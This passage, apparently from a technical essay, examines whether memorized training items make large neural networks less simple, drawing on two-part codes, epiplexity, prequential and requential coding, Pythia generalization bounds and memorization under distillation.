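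Diffusion models can't provide such a test, because at the lowest possible training loss they can only copy their training images. A large and a small model that both reached that loss would compute the same function. The finding that larger models start copying sooner is about the speed of training, so it isn't evidence about which of several equally good fits a model learns.

Verbatim and unintended memorization could threaten the compression version, because stored passages take up bits in any description of the model. However, most of the experiments compared models after the same amount of training data. The larger models usually had a lower loss by then, and the compression version applies only to models with the same loss. The invented-entity experiment of Sobotka and colleagues comes closer to threatening it, since the larger models stored facts faster and generalized less along the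 shared categories. But it also matched the models by training data instead of loss. A direct test would stop training each model at the same loss and compare how many bits each one uses for individual items.

Recall of licences or book passages doesn't contradict the sequence version of the claim, since a model can store those texts and still assign higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones. But memorization could also explain why larger models did better in the GPT-3 experiment. Lists of square numbers and multiplication tables are common online, and a larger model may give them more probability because it has stored more of them. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with simple sequences that don't occur in the training data and seeing whether larger models still do better.

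## Whether stored exceptions make a model less simple

The argument from memorization assumes that stored items lengthen the description of what a model has learned. They do lengthen the description of the model, but they can shorten the description of the data. A two-part code counts both:

total length = *L*(*H*) + log₂(1/*P*(*x* | *H*))

*L*(*H*) is the length of the model *H* in bits, and the second term is the length of the data *x* given that model. Storing an item adds bits to the first term and removes bits from the second.

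### One odd label and one repeated passage

Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs in 100 classes, and one photograph has an odd label. To store that label as an exception, we need log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits to point to the photograph and log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to name the label, or about 22 bits in total. If the general rule gives the odd label a probability of 1/1,024, stating the label without the exception takes 10 bits. Storing the exception therefore makes the total code about 12 bits longer.

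Storing the label would save bits if the rule gave it a probability below about 1 in 5 million. But if odd labels are at all common, a less confident rule does just as well as a list of exceptions. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 labels are odd and follow no pattern. A rule that gives its own answer a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% equally among the remaining classes uses 13.3 bits for each odd label and 0.0145 bits for each ordinary one, or about 7,350 bits in total. A list of exceptions uses about 4,030 bits to identify the 500 photographs and 3,310 to give their labels, or about 7,340 bits in total.

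Storing a passage can reduce the total number of bits if the passage is repeated. Suppose a 150-bit passage occurs 100 times in a billion tokens of text, in documents too far apart for a language model to copy one from another. If the model doesn't store the passage, encoding each copy takes 150 bits, or 15,000 bits in all. If it does, *L*(*H*) grows by 150 bits, and each copy takes about 25 bits to signal that the passage starts there. The total is then about 2,600 bits, a saving of 12,400. Storing the passage already saves about 90 bits when there are two copies, but adds about 30 bits when there is only one.

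Storing repeated items therefore shortens the two-part code, but storing singletons at best leaves its length unchanged. This is compatible with Feldman's theorem that accurate learning requires fitting singletons, because the theorem concerns new examples, where the same kind of item may appear again. The code covers only the training set, where a singleton occurs once. A learner that minimized only the code's length would gain nothing by storing singletons, and leaving them out would make it less accurate on long-tailed data.

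Ordinary training doesn't minimize the two-part code either. The training loss corresponds to the second term alone, so a network can reduce its loss by storing a singleton even when this makes the total code longer.

### Epiplexity and stored noise

One remedy is to count only the structure in the data and leave out the random content. An older measure for single strings, called sophistication, is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. A record of 1,000 coin flips has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of 1,000 bits, which has a short description. But sophistication allows unlimited computation, so data that no practical learner could predict may still count as having a simple explanation.

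Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit. They consider every program *P* that can generate datasets and calculate their probabilities within *T* steps, and choose the one that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E is an average over the datasets *X* that the source could produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the source. The second term, calculated with that program, is the source's time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable within the time limit.

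Random noise has almost no epiplexity. A short program of *c* bits can give every string of *n* random bits the same probability, so the program and the encoded data take *n* + *c* bits in total. No program can encode the data in fewer than *n* bits on average, so the best program has at most *c* bits, however long the data. Storing one particular string in the program would not help, because the average covers all the strings the source could have produced. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which are short programs whose output looks random to any learner with limited time.

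Under epiplexity, odd labels without a pattern are noise and add no structure. But a software licence that appears in every dataset from the same source can count as structure, even if it contains no general rule. Epiplexity therefore separates recurring content from accidental content, which is not quite the same as separating rules from memorized items.

Epiplexity also depends on a data source and a time limit, not on a trained network. If a network stores 10,000 random labels, the epiplexity of the source stays the same, but a full description of the network must include those labels.

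More computation usually increases epiplexity, because larger models can extract more structure from more data. The best description of natural data therefore tends to contain a longer program as the compute budget grows. Finzi and colleagues found an exception with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a short fixed rule. Models that predicted a distant step without calculating the steps in between learned more patterns as compute increased. Above a certain budget, calculating the intermediate steps worked better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because the short rule was enough. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data.

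### Two estimates for the Pythia models

To compare real networks of different sizes, researchers need an estimate of each network's description length. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used two such estimates in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. They took Pythia models at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, and calculated an upper bound on their loss on new tokens.

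For the main bound, they rounded every parameter to 4 bits. The bound is the training loss plus the following terms, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits):

*C* ln *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + the loss added by rounding

*C* is the description length per training token, *V* is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, *C* is about 0.14 nats at every model size. If *V* is 50,000, the first and third terms total about 2 nats and do not shrink as models grow.

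The bound still tightened with scale because larger models had a lower training loss, their loss varied less, and rounding increased it less. By our calculation from the researchers' fitted formula, Σ fell from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion, which reduced its term from 0.28 to 0.12 nats. The bound can't show that larger models store less per parameter, because it assumes 4 bits for every parameter.

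The evidence that stored information grows more slowly than parameters comes from Finzi and colleagues' other estimate, which uses prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the next batch of training data using the current model, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this until training ends. The receiver then has the data and the trained model. To estimate the model's share of the code, they subtracted the length of the data encoded with the finished model from the total code length.

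By this estimate, stored information grew roughly as the square root of model size. The fitted formula gives about 19 bits per parameter at 1 billion parameters and 6 at 10 billion. The estimate drops below 4 bits per parameter only at about 22 billion parameters, more than any Pythia model has.

The estimate's growth rate is more credible than its absolute size. At 1 billion parameters, the estimate is about five times the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings. The subtraction also isn't rigorous, because both code lengths are only upper limits on the true description lengths. Their difference could be too high or too low.

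### How requential coding works

Prequential coding is wasteful as a description of a model because it transmits the exact training data, including everything unpredictable in it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by training the model on batches that it generates itself:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, called the student, and the same random-number seed.
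2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches. Both sides can reproduce the same series.
3. The sender uses a second model, the teacher, to choose one candidate. The teacher normally has the same design as the student and trains on real data. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same probability distribution as the teacher's own output.
4. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
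5. Both sides train the student on that batch and return to step 2.

The receiver ends up with an exact copy of the trained student without needing the teacher. Each message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the average of log₂(*Q*/*P*) over the teacher's outputs, where *Q* is the teacher's probability and *P* is the student's.

For example, suppose the next word is "rain" or "sun". The teacher gives each a probability of 1/2, while the student gives them 1/4 and 3/4. The divergence is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂(2/3), or about 0.21 bits. Encoding a particular word from the teacher with the student's probabilities would take 1.21 bits on average. The extra bit specifies which word came up, and the requential code doesn't need it because any word drawn from the teacher's distribution will do. If the two models agreed completely, the message would take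 almost no bits. Each message has a small overhead, which is negligible for batches of more than 100,000 tokens.

Qiu and colleagues report about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the teacher and the student therefore differ by an average of only 0.05 bits per token during training.

Finding the right candidate would take far too long in practice, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead drew each batch directly from the teacher and calculated how long the message would have been. This shows that a short description exists, even though nobody could feasibly produce it.

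### What happens to the code as models grow

Comparing models at equal loss is the most direct test of the compression version of the simplicity claim. Qiu and colleagues trained models of several sizes and recorded the code length of each when it reached the smallest model's final loss. On two text datasets and one image dataset, larger models needed shorter codes, even though parameter counts grew about a hundredfold. Combining the predictions of up to eight 77-million-parameter models also shortened the code needed to reach a given loss.

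These results support the claim, but each code length is only an upper limit on the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues point out that a larger student also provides more computation for compression. They think smaller models could be compressed further, for example by using a larger model to encode their training data.

Forgetting may also bias the comparison, because the code gets longer with every update and never gets shorter when the student forgets something. A small model needs more training data to reach the target loss, and the Pythia experiments suggest that small models forget more. Its code may therefore include more information that the finished model no longer holds. If a future code could leave out forgotten information, the advantage of larger models might shrink.

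Qiu and colleagues also compared models trained on the same amount of data, 2 billion tokens seen once. The upper bound on loss fell as model size increased. On web text split into single characters, it fell from 1.51 nats per character at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million. The bound can fall even if the larger model has a longer description, as long as its training loss falls by more than the penalty for description length rises.

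When models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code length per parameter fell as a power of model size, excluding the smallest models. The total code length still increased, but more slowly than the number of parameters. If this trend continues, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data will shrink towards zero.

Repeated data had the opposite effect. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the description-length penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound got worse. They interpret this as the model memorizing its training data. The code can only grow during training, however, so some increase was inevitable. The experiment also doesn't compare model sizes, so it can't show whether larger models accumulate more bits from repeated passes.

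Wilson proposed the compression version and co-authored both the Pythia analysis and the requential coding paper. Replication by other researchers would strengthen the evidence.

### Whether stored passages survive in the student

The requential code describes the student exactly, but the student has trained only on the teacher's samples. If the teacher has stored passages that the student lacks, the code leaves them out. A short code for the student would then understate the description length of a model trained in the ordinary way.

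We can roughly predict which passages the student would retain. A teacher that matches its training text well generates each passage about as often as the text contains it. If the student trains on the same number of tokens, a passage with 100 copies in the original text will appear about 100 times in the student's training data. A passage with one copy will appear about once if the teacher has stored it completely, and less often otherwise. One exposure is seldom enough for word-for-word recall, so the student should retain many repeated passages and lose most of those that appeared only once in the original text.

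Experiments on distillation mostly fit this prediction. Distillation can suppress memorization in image classifiers, and Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities, and an ordinary model of the same size directly on the passages. The teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher reproduced and the ordinary model didn't.

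Requential coding trains the student on samples from the teacher instead of the teacher's probabilities. When Borkar and colleagues trained a student on text generated by the teacher, it also reproduced 0.07% of the passages, but the number inherited only from the teacher rose to 50. They had prompted the teacher with the first 50 tokens of each real passage, which makes it more likely to reproduce the rest. In requential coding, the teacher generates text without these prompts, so fewer of its stored passages should reach the student. But Qiu and colleagues used teachers and students of the same size, so their students had more capacity to memorize the text they were trained on.

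Machine translation provides some evidence in the other direction. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than models of the same size trained on the originals. The students also had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorization, in which a model produces the full translation after seeing only part of the source sentence. But they did not reproduce examples with high memorization scores unusually often. Distillation can therefore preserve some memorized text without preserving the rare examples that matter most in Feldman's theory.

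A teacher's full probabilities can also reveal items that never appear in the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers on random data, which can be fit only by memorizing it. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities for some of the data could recover information about the rest, in some cases perfectly. Requential coding transmits only samples, so this leak is less direct, but many samples together reveal a lot about the probabilities they were drawn from.

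The requential code probably misses many of the singletons that an ordinary model stores. This matters more for models trained for many passes than for models that see their data once, which have less opportunity to store singletons. The result at equal loss therefore shows that larger students have shorter known descriptions, but it extends to ordinary models only if the missing singletons take up few bits.

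### Three ways of counting bits

Statements that larger models store "more" or "less" can refer to total bits, bits per parameter or bits per training token. These can move in different directions:

| Measurement | Total bits | Bits per parameter | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, same data for all sizes (Morris and colleagues) | Rise | Flat at about 3.6 | Rise |
| Capacity, 20 tokens per parameter (Morris and colleagues) | Rise | Flat at about 3.6 | Flat at about 0.18 |
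| Requential code, 20 tokens per parameter (Qiu and colleagues) | Rise more slowly than size | Fall | Fall |
| Requential code, equal loss (Qiu and colleagues) | Fall | Fall | Depends on how soon each size reaches that loss |

The simplicity claim depends on total bits, which measure the length of the whole description. A fall in bits per parameter shows only that the description grows more slowly than the model. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a description of 1 billion bits, and a model with 10 billion parameters has a description of 6 billion bits. The larger model uses 0.6 bits per parameter instead of 1, but its description is six times as long.

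The penalty in the generalization bound depends on bits per training token. In the same example, with 20 tokens per parameter, this figure falls from 0.05 for the smaller model to 0.03 for the larger, so the larger model can have a better guarantee on new data despite being more complex in total. This result is compatible with the simplicity claim, since the larger model also fits the data better, but it isn't evidence for the claim. Only the last row of the table compares models with the same loss.

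The capacity and requential figures also measure different things. Capacity counts only individual items, while the requential code covers everything the student has learned, including grammar and general knowledge. The code doesn't show how many of its bits describe particular passages.

### The best case for each verdict

The case for counting exceptions as complexity is strongest when they have no pattern. If a network reproduces 50,000 random labels from 100 classes, its description must contain about 332,000 bits, because typical random labels can't be compressed much below that. The exceptions also matter for predicting what the network will do, because the general rule is wrong for each one.

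On the other hand, stored exceptions may add little to the description of a simple rule. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model reproduced about 1,000 more passages than the student. At 150 bits each, those passages would take 150,000 bits. The requential estimate is about 1 bit per parameter, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 1.4 billion bits to describe. The additional passages would lengthen that description by only about 0.01%, though partly stored passages would add more.

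The rule can also work without its exceptions. On CIFAR-100, removing influential training images lowered accuracy almost only on the test images paired with them. If a larger network saves a million bits by finding a shorter rule and uses 100,000 bits to store additional exceptions, it is still simpler overall.

I find the second verdict more plausible for language models that train on most of their text only once, since that text contains far more tokens than they could store individually. It is much less certain for models that make many passes over a small dataset, because stored items could take up a large share of the description. For a network that has fitted random labels, the first verdict is clearly right, because there is no rule for the labels to be exceptions to.
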